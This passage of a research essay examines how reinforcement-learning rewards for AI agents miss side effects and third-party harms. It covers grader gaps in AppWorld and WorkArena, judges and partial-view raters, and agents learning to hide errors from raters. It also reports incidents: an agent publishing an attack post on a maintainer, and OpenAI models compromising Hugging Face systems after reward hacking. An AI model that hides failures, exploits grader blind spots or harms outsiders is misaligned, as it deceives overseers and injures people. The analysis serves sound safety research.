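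Abrich then worked out how three published training methods would score this run. According to their papers, all three train on 90 AppWorld tasks. The benchmark's released training set also has 90 tasks, including the three dinner tasks.

- CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes.
- Entropy-Preserving RL uses the fraction of tests that pass.
- ProCredit, the method of Ma and colleagues, adds a bonus for progress to the all-tests reward, based on the share of initially failing tests that now pass.

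All three rewards depend only on the test results. The run with the duplicate passes every test the correct run passes, so it earns the same maximum reward R, and the multiplier (R − b) in the policy update is the same for both. (A method might still divide the credit among the agent's turns differently.) Training on these tests therefore gives the agent no incentive to check whether a request that seemed to time out went through before sending another.

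One line of code fixes the problem. Abrich added a test requiring exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money, and a similar count for the song queue. The amended tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, including one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked. The new tests caught the duplicates but missed this other unwanted action, as one would expect when people add protections one at a time.

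Premise 3 is weak for this kind of harm because it is easy to penalize once someone has found the gap in the grader. Abrich found these gaps by reading the graders' code.

### A warning flag that disappeared

WorkArena's grader has a safeguard against unrequested changes. A script in the web page raises a flag if the agent changes a form field that isn't part of the task, and the grader gives a reward of 0 if it finds the flag. But the script stores the flag in the page, so the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When Abrich called the grader once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been changed. The saved records still contained the unwanted values, but the grader checked only the requested fields there and relied on the flag for the rest.

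Calling the grader after every field entry caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first, and in all four runs that chose an extra drop-down option last. But the grader still gave full reward to all eight runs in which the last field filled was an extra text field or a field linking to another record. Abrich thinks the cause is timing. A drop-down registers a change as soon as the user picks an option, while a text field registers it only when the user leaves the field. If the user's next click is the submit button, the flag is probably set just before the page disappears. A modified grader that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

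In this case, the grader's designer had thought of the harm and written a check for it, but the evidence was usually gone by the time the check ran. Whether training penalizes a harm can depend on details as small as the order in which an agent fills in a form.

### How far the audit goes

The audit establishes that these reward formulas wouldn't discourage duplicate requests, but not that reinforcement learning would make agents send them, because Abrich trained no policy. Abrich also chose the edits by hand after reading the graders' code, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often graders miss side effects in general, and the contrast between the two rows of the table partly reflects where Abrich looked. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tested was a repeat of the last write. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons produced no usable result, and the other 36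 came from only two of the four kinds of form.

In AppWorld's released records of earlier agents, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call with identical contents, so agents do make this mistake without anyone planting it. None of the 29 was among the 89 passing runs, so a repeated payment request never earned an undeserved pass in these records. Nine of the 29 failed a test that required exactly one new request, and the other 20 failed other checks. The records come from the benchmark's test tasks, though, so they provide little evidence of how often agents would repeat the call on the affected training tasks.

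A parallel 2026 study by Sun comes closer to a broad survey. According to Abrich, Sun altered saved end states rather than runs and applied the official graders of three benchmarks, τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all in ToolSandbox, and all were collateral changes, meaning changes to something outside the task. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox as grading by milestones the agent should reach and forbidden events. That may explain the misses, since the grader would not catch a change that nobody had listed as forbidden.

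Sun's result is more reassuring about graders overall than Abrich's WorkArena figure, but both suggest that graders miss the same kinds of errors. Sun's result doesn't contradict the AppWorld finding, because Sun's AppWorld sample had no collateral change that could be tested.

### Judges that read the whole record

Developers could give a language model the full record of a run and ask it whether anything went wrong, instead of writing a separate check for each kind of harm. In principle, the model can detect a harm that nobody listed in advance.

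In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in this role. They hired people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. They then swapped the instructions within pairs to get runs that look finished but don't fit the request. The benchmark has 1,373 cases, and the typical recording has about 120 steps. Reviewers sorted the mismatches into types, including "bad side effect", in which the run achieves the goal but includes an unrequested action that creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup work.

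Judges did worst at identifying side effects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through the coding tool Codex, had the highest score on these, correctly identifying 24.1 percent of the 232 cases. It identified 77.7 percent of the runs that missed the main goal and 72.9 percent of those that misread a detail. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12.1 percent of the side effects, and two Gemma models identified none.

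To score on this measure, a judge had to reject the run and also name the right type of mistake, so the result does not mean that the best judge let three-quarters of side effects through. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 90 percent of all 301 mismatched runs, so it failed to reject about 30. Even if all 30 were side effects, it still rejected at least 77 of the 107 side-effect cases in that part. When it failed to score on a side effect, it had usually rejected the run for a different reason.

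A pass-or-fail reward drops by the same amount whether the judge rejects a run for the right reason or the wrong one. The reason matters if a developer wants to punish a leaked file more severely than a misread date. GPT-5.5 was also strict in general, rejecting 28 percent of the correct runs in the harder part. A judge that strict would take reward away from much careful work.

Some side effects got past a strong judge. In one case, the instruction involved the project tool Trello and the messaging app Slack, and the recording showed an unrequested post to an all-staff channel. GPT-5.5 rejected the run, but Claude Opus 4.7 accepted it. Claude Opus 4.7 also accepted a run that published a changelog nobody had asked for. Both recordings showed the side effect, but a judge checking for the requested work would have found that work there too.

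The comparison is a limited guide to training. People made these recordings by following a different instruction, so the "mistakes" are coherent work, unlike the loops, crashes and gradual drift of real agents. The judges also had only screenshots and action logs, not the applications' data. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

### People who see only part of the work

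Human raters have the same problem and often see less. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare attempts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training maximizes the predicted preference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the rater sees only part of each attempt.

In their main example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the rater reads a log of the output. The agent can add a few characters to a command to keep any error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, so the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install that package.

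Lang and colleagues assume that the rater judges an attempt by its expected value, given what the log contains:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here s is what happened, o is the part the rater sees, and s′ runs over everything that could have happened. G(s′) is how good each possibility would be, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater assigns to it after seeing o. Standard training treats the rater's estimate as if it were the true value G(s).

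Suppose a rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −7, and no attempt at 0. When the log shows no error, the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes no attempt, so the log is worth −7p. A trusting rater with p = 0.5 values it at −3.5, which is better than the −5 for a visible error, so training favors hiding errors. A suspicious rater with p = 0.9 values it at −6.3, so training favors leaving errors visible. The preference switches at p = 5/7, or about 0.71. When Lang and colleagues ran their own version of this example, the agent's behavior changed exactly where their theory predicted.

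They call this failure deceptive inflation, which means that the agent looks better than a truly optimal agent would because the rater overestimates it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent pays a real cost to avoid being underestimated. In their second example, a successful installation normally prints nothing, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't look best, the first must show at least one of these two failures. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.)

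Their examples concern the requested work, but the formula applies to side effects too. On most Unix-like systems, the standard command for deleting a file prints nothing when it succeeds. An agent that deletes somebody's results during a task can produce the same log as one that leaves them alone, so the rater would give both the same estimate. The rater could become more suspicious of agents in general, but that would lower the scores of both careful and careless attempts.

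One possible remedy is to model what the rater believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases in which standard training had gone wrong. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore contain no information about how much the rater minds the hiding when the installation succeeds, and no correction can recover that preference from them.

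*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) follows up with a simpler proposal for some cases, showing the reward model only what the rater saw. Otherwise the reward model may read the full record, including an error hidden from the rater, and learn from the rater's approval that hidden errors are good. Restricting its input prevents this but doesn't supply the missing evidence, so the reward model still wouldn't penalize a silent deletion.

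Other proposals give the rater more information, as *RLHS* does with simulated outcomes. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many ratings based on partial evidence with a few based on the full record, which take more work, or letting raters question the agent about what it did. Questioning the agent works only if it answers truthfully, and getting it to do so is itself an unsolved problem.

### Comparing the whole state

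When an agent works on a database, the grader can avoid much of this problem by comparing the entire database with the one that a correct run would leave behind. Then nobody has to list the things to protect.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer service agents on their messages and the final state of a database. In one task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis ends up returning a water bottle. The agent may look up anything, but the reward is 1 only if the final database is identical to the goal database, where the return is the only change, and the agent's messages contain the required amounts. If the agent also canceled someone else's order, the reward would be 0.

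Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply a similar idea to copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. Their grader compares the database before and after the run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or modified. Every change must match a stated requirement or involve a field the task explicitly ignores, such as a timestamp. A single unexplained change reduces the score to zero, however much of the task the agent completed. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and would miss changes to unrelated data, but under the rule Yao and colleagues give, the whole database must match.

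*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Its grader also compares the final records with a correct version and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. A grader of this kind would catch AppWorld's fourth payment request and WorkArena's extra form field even if no one had anticipated them. State comparison catches unrequested changes that are still in the compared database when the episode ends, which covers a large class of harms, including many that matter to businesses.

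τ-bench's reward doesn't cover harms that leave the final database as it should be. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still earn full reward. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench supports extra checks on actions and communication but leaves them out of the main reward in most tasks.

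Such violations are common. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found at least one violation of procedure or of interaction quality in about 27 percent of GPT-5's successful runs, and in 78 percent of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These numbers are a poor measure of harm, however. The violations in *Willful Disobedience* include sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message, and doing simple arithmetic without the required calculator. Breaking such rules usually hurts nobody. But the figures do show that agents can break rules without affecting the final state, and some rules, like asking before spending a customer's money, exist to prevent harm.

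State comparison also misses effects that the database doesn't represent. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to grading, which is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use Slack. But an agent might post a confidential salary list to a company-wide channel, notice the mistake and delete the post. If deletion removes the record, the database looks the same before and after, even though fifty people may have read the list. According to Microsoft, grading by final state works only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change.

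The comparison must also use the state the agent left. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database to replay the correct solution and never restores the agent's final state. The benchmark's own scoring was correct, but a separate program that graded the run afterward compared the correct solution with itself, so it passed an agent that had changed nothing and only said goodbye.

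A larger obstacle is that the method requires a correct final state that is known in advance. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. That is feasible for returning a water bottle, but a software bug may have dozens of good fixes, each of which changes different files, so there is no single correct version of the code to compare with. A grader could still require everything outside the repository to stay the same, which would have saved the results directory. Inside the repository, someone has to decide which changes are part of the fix and which are damage.

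## Harms to people who are not the agent's users

The price-collecting agent can take a small shop's website offline and still earn full reward, even when the grader can see the outage. This is partly because of who decides what the reward measures.

### Principals and third parties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Among third parties, Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, single out the counterparty, such as a vendor in a negotiation. The agent deals with the counterparty on its principal's behalf, and the counterparty's interests may conflict with the principal's. The coworker who received two payment requests for one dinner was also a third party, as are the shop's customers, who never deal with the agent.

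Many of the losses an agent causes third parties are legitimate. An agent that bargains a vendor down costs the vendor money, and an agent that books the last table disappoints somebody else. Li and Shi argue that "help whoever you are talking to" is the wrong objective in such settings, and their benchmark scores loyalty to the principal, the party the agent acts for. So a developer can't subtract every outsider's loss from the reward. The harms of concern are those that a considerate person doing the same job would avoid, such as taking down a shop's website to compare prices.

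An agent's reward comes from people whose concerns differ from those of the outsiders it might harm, such as a shop owner. A test author checks whether the code works, a rater judges whether an answer is good, and a customer reports whether the errand got done. Some raters will still mark an agent down for treating a stranger badly, but they have to notice it and decide that it matters, and they lose nothing if they don't.

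We can write the reward as

R = u − w · h

where u is the value of the result to the principals, h is the harm to third parties and w is the weight the grader gives that harm. Say the fast method collects 500 prices and crashes the site, while a slower method collects 490 and leaves it running. With one point per price and w = 0, the fast method wins by 10 points however large h is. Measuring h more accurately makes no difference until someone also raises w.

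### Externalities, and where the analogy fails

Economists would call the shop's losses an externality. If a paint factory dumps waste in a river, neither the factory nor its customers pay for the fish that die downstream. The traditional remedy is to tax the factory for the damage.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use people's online accounts for them. Such agents can impose costs on the platform and on third parties, for example through fraud risk or heavy system load. The model writes these costs as

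K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ · i)

Here, i is the agent developer's investment, ρ₀ is the cost with no investment, and ρ₁ is how well investment reduces risk. With ρ₀ = 100 and ρ₁ = 1, the first unit of investment cuts the cost from 100 to 50, and the second cuts it to about 33. The total value of the arrangement is net of K, but a developer who pays none of K has no direct reason to count those savings.

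*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook with its own economic model of agents, says that the field still needs to measure the harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment. It also notes that some actions benefit outsiders, and that a complete account would subtract those benefits from the harms.

A tax changes what the factory does because its managers want profit and can now increase it by dumping less. The analogy fails for an agent, which doesn't pay its developer's fines. If a court fined a developer $1 million for the shop's outage, the agent's parameters wouldn't change. The fine affects the policy only if someone at the company changes the training, perhaps by adding a check for server errors to the grader. The company might instead cap the agent's request rate from outside, or just pay the fine. A cap would protect the shop as well as retraining would,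 but it wouldn't change the agent's policy.

A penalty included in the grader can be more thorough than a tax because it applies to every training attempt, including those that cause harm too small for anyone to sue over.

The fine may also never arrive. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to an outside service and slows it down for everyone else. The provider can see the traffic but can't tell whose agent is sending it.

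### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences and then checked whether the models had become less honest. Depending on the setting, the model wrote a sales pitch from a description of a real electronics product, a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. It wrote two versions each time. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different life stories, read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

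Rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, discards the losing version and makes the winning one more likely. This is the policy update described earlier, with a reward of 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and a baseline of 0. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought. El and Zou did not test the group methods now common for agents, which also make losing attempts less likely, but the methods they did test likewise reinforce whatever the audience prefers.

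They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source material and looked for problems such as false claims. The table gives results for text feedback. The gain in approval is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent.

| Setting and model | Gain in approval (points) | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
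|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the election statements also rose by two to three percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the social media posts rose by less than half a point. Across both training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

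The paper's headline numbers look larger because they are relative, and some of them combine different training runs. For sales, the abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. That 14 percent is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand, and it may be noise. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of them Llama's rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training. The rise in disinformation from Qwen on social media is much better supported, since the rate was below 2 percent in every run before training and above 4.6 percent in every run afterward.

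El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The study compares the same models before and after training, so the changes can be attributed directly to it. How much harm the training adds depends heavily on what the audience likes.

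The third parties differ between settings. In sales, the principal is the seller, so the customer is a third party, though one whose vote helps set the reward. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A customer who can see only the pitches can't penalize that unsupported claim, and a buyer who later finds out can't change their vote. Sellers who lose business because they described their products honestly have no vote.

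In the election setting, the principal is the candidate. The third parties include voters who believe a false statement, opponents the trained models accused of an assault on the constitution, and people who live under the winner without having voted. On social media, the principal is whoever runs the account. The approval comes from readers, not from the people in the story or anyone who hears it secondhand. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but a trained model's post put the number at 80.

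Customers can influence the reward without it reflecting their interests, because their votes measure only whether a message persuaded them. El and Zou suggest that real users might give better feedback than simulated ones, since they can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. Their test with real people, on the sales task, measured only which messages people preferred. Participants chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

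### Training on profit

A reward that ignores third parties can also leave them better off. Tran and Yu (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices in a simulated market with two firms. The reward was profit, with later profits discounted. Customers, the third parties here, affected the reward only through what they bought.

Tran and Yu report prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The smallest model started at about 13, a price so high that it earned only 13 percent of the competitive profit. Training it against copies of itself brought its prices down to roughly 0 within 50 rounds of updates. Training it against a rival that copied its last price brought them down to about 1 instead, because the rival would match any price cut in the next period.

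The customers had no weight in either run. They did well when competition made low prices profitable and badly when the rival's behavior made high prices profitable. The good result was also somewhat accidental, because the model trained against its own copies had learned to charge a fixed markup over cost and ignore what its rival did. This is direct evidence about reinforcement learning, although it comes from very small models in a toy market.

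*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) tested agents in text-based games, where the victims are fictional characters. The language-model agent that scored the most points also committed the most ethical violations, and reinforcement learning agents showed a similar trend.

### Agents that email, buy and post

Most tests of harm to non-users evaluate finished agents, so they can't show how much of the behavior came from training. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of businesses and people with inboxes and phone lines. Some tasks tempted the assistant to contact somebody without permission or to repeat a private detail where others could read it. The researchers, who work for the company Wajo, compared Wajo's assistant with three general models given only basic instructions.

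The general models avoided unapproved contact in 45 to 68 percent of runs and kept private details private in 62 to 82 percent. Wajo's assistant did so in 93 and 91 percent, respectively. Its transcripts include an email to a landlord whom the user was only complaining about and a message that disclosed a relative's diagnosis to other people. The assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as it did without its guardrails, but a guardrail held them until the user had answered. This is a real-world version of capping the request rate from outside, because other people received fewer emails even though the policy did not change.

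Olieslagers and colleagues define a violation by what the user agreed to. In the matched control tasks, the user wants the same detail shared because the recipient needs it, so sharing it is correct. This definition is sensible for a personal assistant, but it leaves the relative's own wishes out of the score, so the test measures harm to outsiders only when it coincides with a breach of the user's trust.

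*SEAM* (2026) focuses on everyday hazards such as allergies, drug interactions and risks to children. The agent can spot the danger only by combining two harmless-looking facts from different screens. For example, an agent might be ordering a cake for an office party while the guest list, open in another window, mentions a nut allergy. *SEAM* reports that agents cause such harms despite having knowledge of them. The person in danger could be the user or someone else, so *SEAM* tests attention to hazards, which third parties depend on, but does not specifically test concern for third parties.

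*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that each had an owner but constantly dealt with other people. The agents sometimes revealed sensitive information by posting it in the wrong place, such as a public chat channel. The paper attributes such failures partly to agents not recognizing when a situation exceeds their competence, which is different from saying that the reward ignored the people affected.

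Pressure to hit a target seems to matter too. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios, each with a performance target that an agent could reach by breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from 0 to 62.8 percent, and most models were at 25 percent or higher. The pressure came from the scenarios, so the results don't show what training contributed. The model with no violations shows that this behavior isn't inevitable in a modern agent.

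### Open-source maintainers and Hugging Face

Other people's coding agents make more work for volunteers who maintain free software. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, on a surge of low-quality contributions that strains maintainers' ability to review code. Matplotlib now requires each contribution to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. Training might contribute to the surge, since an agent that learns from whether its patch passes tests isn't penalized for taking up a reviewer's time. But nobody has traced the surge to training, and the ease of generating code would probably cause it anyway.

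In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not ordered the post or read it beforehand. In a later installment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

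The harm to Shambaugh was immediate and public, but its link to training is weak. The operator had switched between models from several companies and didn't name them. The agent also had a personality file that called it a programming "God" and told it not to back down, and it may have edited that file itself. Those instructions are a simpler explanation for the harm than the rewards used to train the models.

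OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI models under evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the task. OpenAI found that a training run behind the main model had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, and it says this may have contributed to the incident.

### Written duties to other people

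A developer who wants to protect outsiders can write their interests into the model's rules and have a grader apply those rules. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. The constitution also sets a higher standard for things Claude does without instructions, which covers most side effects, such as the price-collecting agent's thousands of requests a second.

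The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the errors an assistant should avoid, and recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage.

Reinforcement learning can account for harms to third parties if the grader penalizes them. If a model grader with rules against such harms reads the log and deducts 20 points for crashing the shop's site, the slower method scores 10 points higher, even though the shop's owner has no say in the grading. In El and Zou's experiment, GPT-4o could identify many of the false claims by checking them against the source material, and the same check could have lowered the reward during training. A real harm can lead to this kind of change. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well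 as whether it did.

The rules have to affect the reward, though. El and Zou's models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, but training still made most of them less truthful. MJ Rathbun's personality file included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution but concedes that Claude might not always live up to it.

Even a grader with good rules can judge only from the transcript. *TrustMI* (2026) describes requests that affect a particular person about whom the assistant has only the user's account, such as a request for help with a noise complaint to a landlord about a neighbor. If the user has invented the noise, the letter will still look reasonable to a fair-minded grader. The grader can reward the agent for careful wording or for asking a question, but it can't get the neighbor's account.

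Some harms also don't look like harms in any single transcript. A thousand agents that each send a modest number of requests could together bring down a small website, and each log would look normal until the errors began. Similarly, many slightly more populist campaign statements could together make an election coarser. A grader could penalize each statement, but someone would have to decide how much it contributes to that harm.

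Protecting outsiders can also hurt the people an agent works for. In most of the messages that Wajo's privacy guardrail changed, it removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, so a grader that follows the constitution has to weigh harm to outsiders against harm to the people the agent works for. If the penalty for third-party harm is too high, the agent stops collecting prices altogether.

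Complaints from the people affected would help graders identify many of these harms, because they would provide evidence missing from the transcript. Few agent systems seem to collect such complaints. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined. It rarely found any notice to those people, a reference number for the agent's action, or a way to challenge the action.

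## When training ignores carelessness and when it rewards it

The agent that wiped the results directory earned the same reward as agents that left it alone. By crashing the shop's website, the price-collecting agent earned 10 points more than one that kept the site running.

If a careless habit doesn't affect the reward, it may happen to become more or less common with further training, but a cautious model should stay about as cautious as it was. If attempts with the habit score better, training reinforces it, and more training makes the agent less careful. Training that doesn't penalize a harm therefore doesn't necessarily encourage it. Abrich makes this distinction, writing that training on AppWorld's tests would neither correct an agent that sends duplicate payment requests nor push one toward sending them.

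### An agent that sometimes looks first

Suppose an agent is about to delete a directory. With probability p it lists the contents first, and otherwise it deletes right away. The grader only runs the tests. If attempts that check pass at rate R_check and attempts that skip the check pass at rate R_skip, the expected reward is

J = p · R_check + (1 − p) · R_skip

A language model computes its probabilities from underlying scores. Let x be the score in favor of checking, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The expected policy gradient on x is then

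dJ/dx = p(1 − p)(R_check − R_skip)

If both kinds of attempt pass 80 percent of the time, the gradient is zero. Now suppose checking uses up steps, so some attempts run out of time. Attempts that check pass 80 percent of the time, and attempts that skip the check pass 84 percent. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.04) = −0.01, which pushes the agent toward not checking.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the push toward skipping checks weak when the agent nearly always checks, because there are few skipped checks for training to reward. At p = 0.99, the gradient is only about −0.0004. The push gets stronger as p falls, until p reaches 0.5.

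A grader that catches some of the damage may still reward skipping the check. Suppose skipping causes harm in 5 percent of runs, checking prevents it, and the grader deducts 1 point for each harm it detects. If the grader detects a share d of the harms, skipping earns 0.84 − 0.05d on average, while checking earns 0.80. Checking therefore earns more only if d is above 0.8. A grader that caught three-quarters of the harms might look quite good in an audit, but it would still train the agent to stop checking.

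Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, find a similar condition in a more general setting. They correct training using audits that establish whether responses are really correct. This makes correct responses more likely, and incorrect responses that the verifier accepts less likely, provided that the correction outweighs the ordinary reward's pressure toward errors. They also show that developers generally can't detect these errors from what they observe during ordinary training.

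A larger penalty reduces the share of harms the grader would need to detect, to only 20 percent at 4 points per harm. But many group methods limit the effect of a penalty by dividing each attempt's multiplier by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 of 16 attempts score the same and a penalty puts the other below them, that attempt's multiplier is −√15, or about −3.9, however large the penalty is. In a group where 13 of 16 attempts pass, an ordinary failure gets about −2.1. So even a 1,000-point penalty discourages the deletion less than twice as strongly as failing the tests would.

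All these numbers are invented, and looking first could easily raise the pass rate instead of lowering it, because listing a directory sometimes shows the agent where the relevant files are. In that case, an agent trained with an outcome-based reward learns to look first, even though nobody grades what it deletes.

### What moves a habit that the reward ignores

In a group of 16 attempts where half check first and pass rates are near 80 percent, chance alone will typically make the average rewards of the two halves differ by about 0.2, five times the 0.04 gap in the example. A single update can therefore push the habit of checking strongly in either direction. If checking first doesn't affect the reward, the reward won't correct that shift afterward.

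Luck matters less in long runs, because random pushes partly cancel while a consistent push keeps adding up. After about 1,600 attempts, a gap of 0.04 is twice the size of the noise. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If one attempt in a thousand involved a decision to check before deleting, that gap would be about 16 times the noise, and even a gap of half a percentage point would be noticeable. So a habit that seems neutral in a small experiment might not be neutral enough for training to ignore in a run of this size. Averaging helps little with very rare actions, such as deleting a customer's backup ten times in 100 million attempts, because there are so few cases to average over.

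Drift can also stop when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The group methods then make no update for that task, so training does not directly strengthen or weaken a habit on tasks the agent always passes.

The best direct evidence that neutral traits mostly change little comes from Soubki and colleagues, who tracked 15 internal features of a small language model while training it on math word problems. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network, identified with a separate tool. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, while those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. The five features with almost no link to the reward stayed near their starting levels overall, apart from some temporary changes. However, the training lasted only 20 updates and included a small penalty for moving away from the starting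 model.

A habit can also change because training rewards something else that uses the same parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how an update changes the probability of an attempt. The change depends on the rewards of other attempts, weighted by how strongly training on each one affects this attempt, plus a term for the noise in the batch. The equation multiplies the summed effect of the other attempts by this attempt's current probability, so they have little influence on an attempt that is already very unlikely.

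Reflection ran into this while training Beam, when some tasks required the agent to ask a simulated user follow-up questions. Afterward, the model also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection added graders that penalized the model for asking needless follow-ups or asking for clarification instead of answering, and the questions became less frequent.

An agent that asks before acting is often a careful one, so this sort of spread could make a model safer on tasks where nobody rewards asking. But a penalty for needless questions in a chat could spread too, and might make the agent less likely to ask before deleting someone's files. Reflection doesn't report testing for that.

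*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Telling these pressures apart matters because the fixes differ. If an agent stops checking because checks use up steps, the developer can raise the step limit, but that won't help if the agent stops because training on other tasks discouraged questions and delays.

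The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts all of these changes. In its usual form, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. For the checking habit, the best value of the score x is

x* = x₀ + (R_check − R_skip) / β

where x₀ is the starting score. If the gap is zero, the optimum is to keep the habit as it was. With a gap of −0.04 and a starting probability of 50 percent, β = 0.1 would leave the agent checking about 40 percent of the time, while β = 0.01 would leave it checking only about 2 percent of the time. A weak penalty thus protects neutral habits much better than it protects habits that cost reward. It protects bad habits just as well as good ones.

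### How limits on time and length break the tie

The 4-point gap in the example came from a limit on steps. If the limit is 40 and the agent needs all 40 steps to fix the bug, one extra step to list the directory makes the attempt fail. The gap is the share of attempts that finish so close to the limit that checking pushes them over it. Raising the limit or training the agent to waste fewer steps elsewhere would shrink the gap. In *LiteResearcher*, far fewer attempts hit the length limit as training went on, so the pressure to skip checking may be much stronger early in training than later.

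A length penalty lowers the reward for every extra step or word, even when the agent has plenty of time. A speed bonus has the same effect, since an agent that checks first misses part of the bonus. These reductions are small compared with the reward for passing, but dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge them. Suppose all 16 attempts pass, eight of them check first, and checking lowers the reward by 0.01 points. The rewards are 0.99 and 1.00, with an average of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The careful attempts get a multiplier of −1 and the careless ones +1, the same multipliers that failing and passing attempts get in a group where half pass and half fail.

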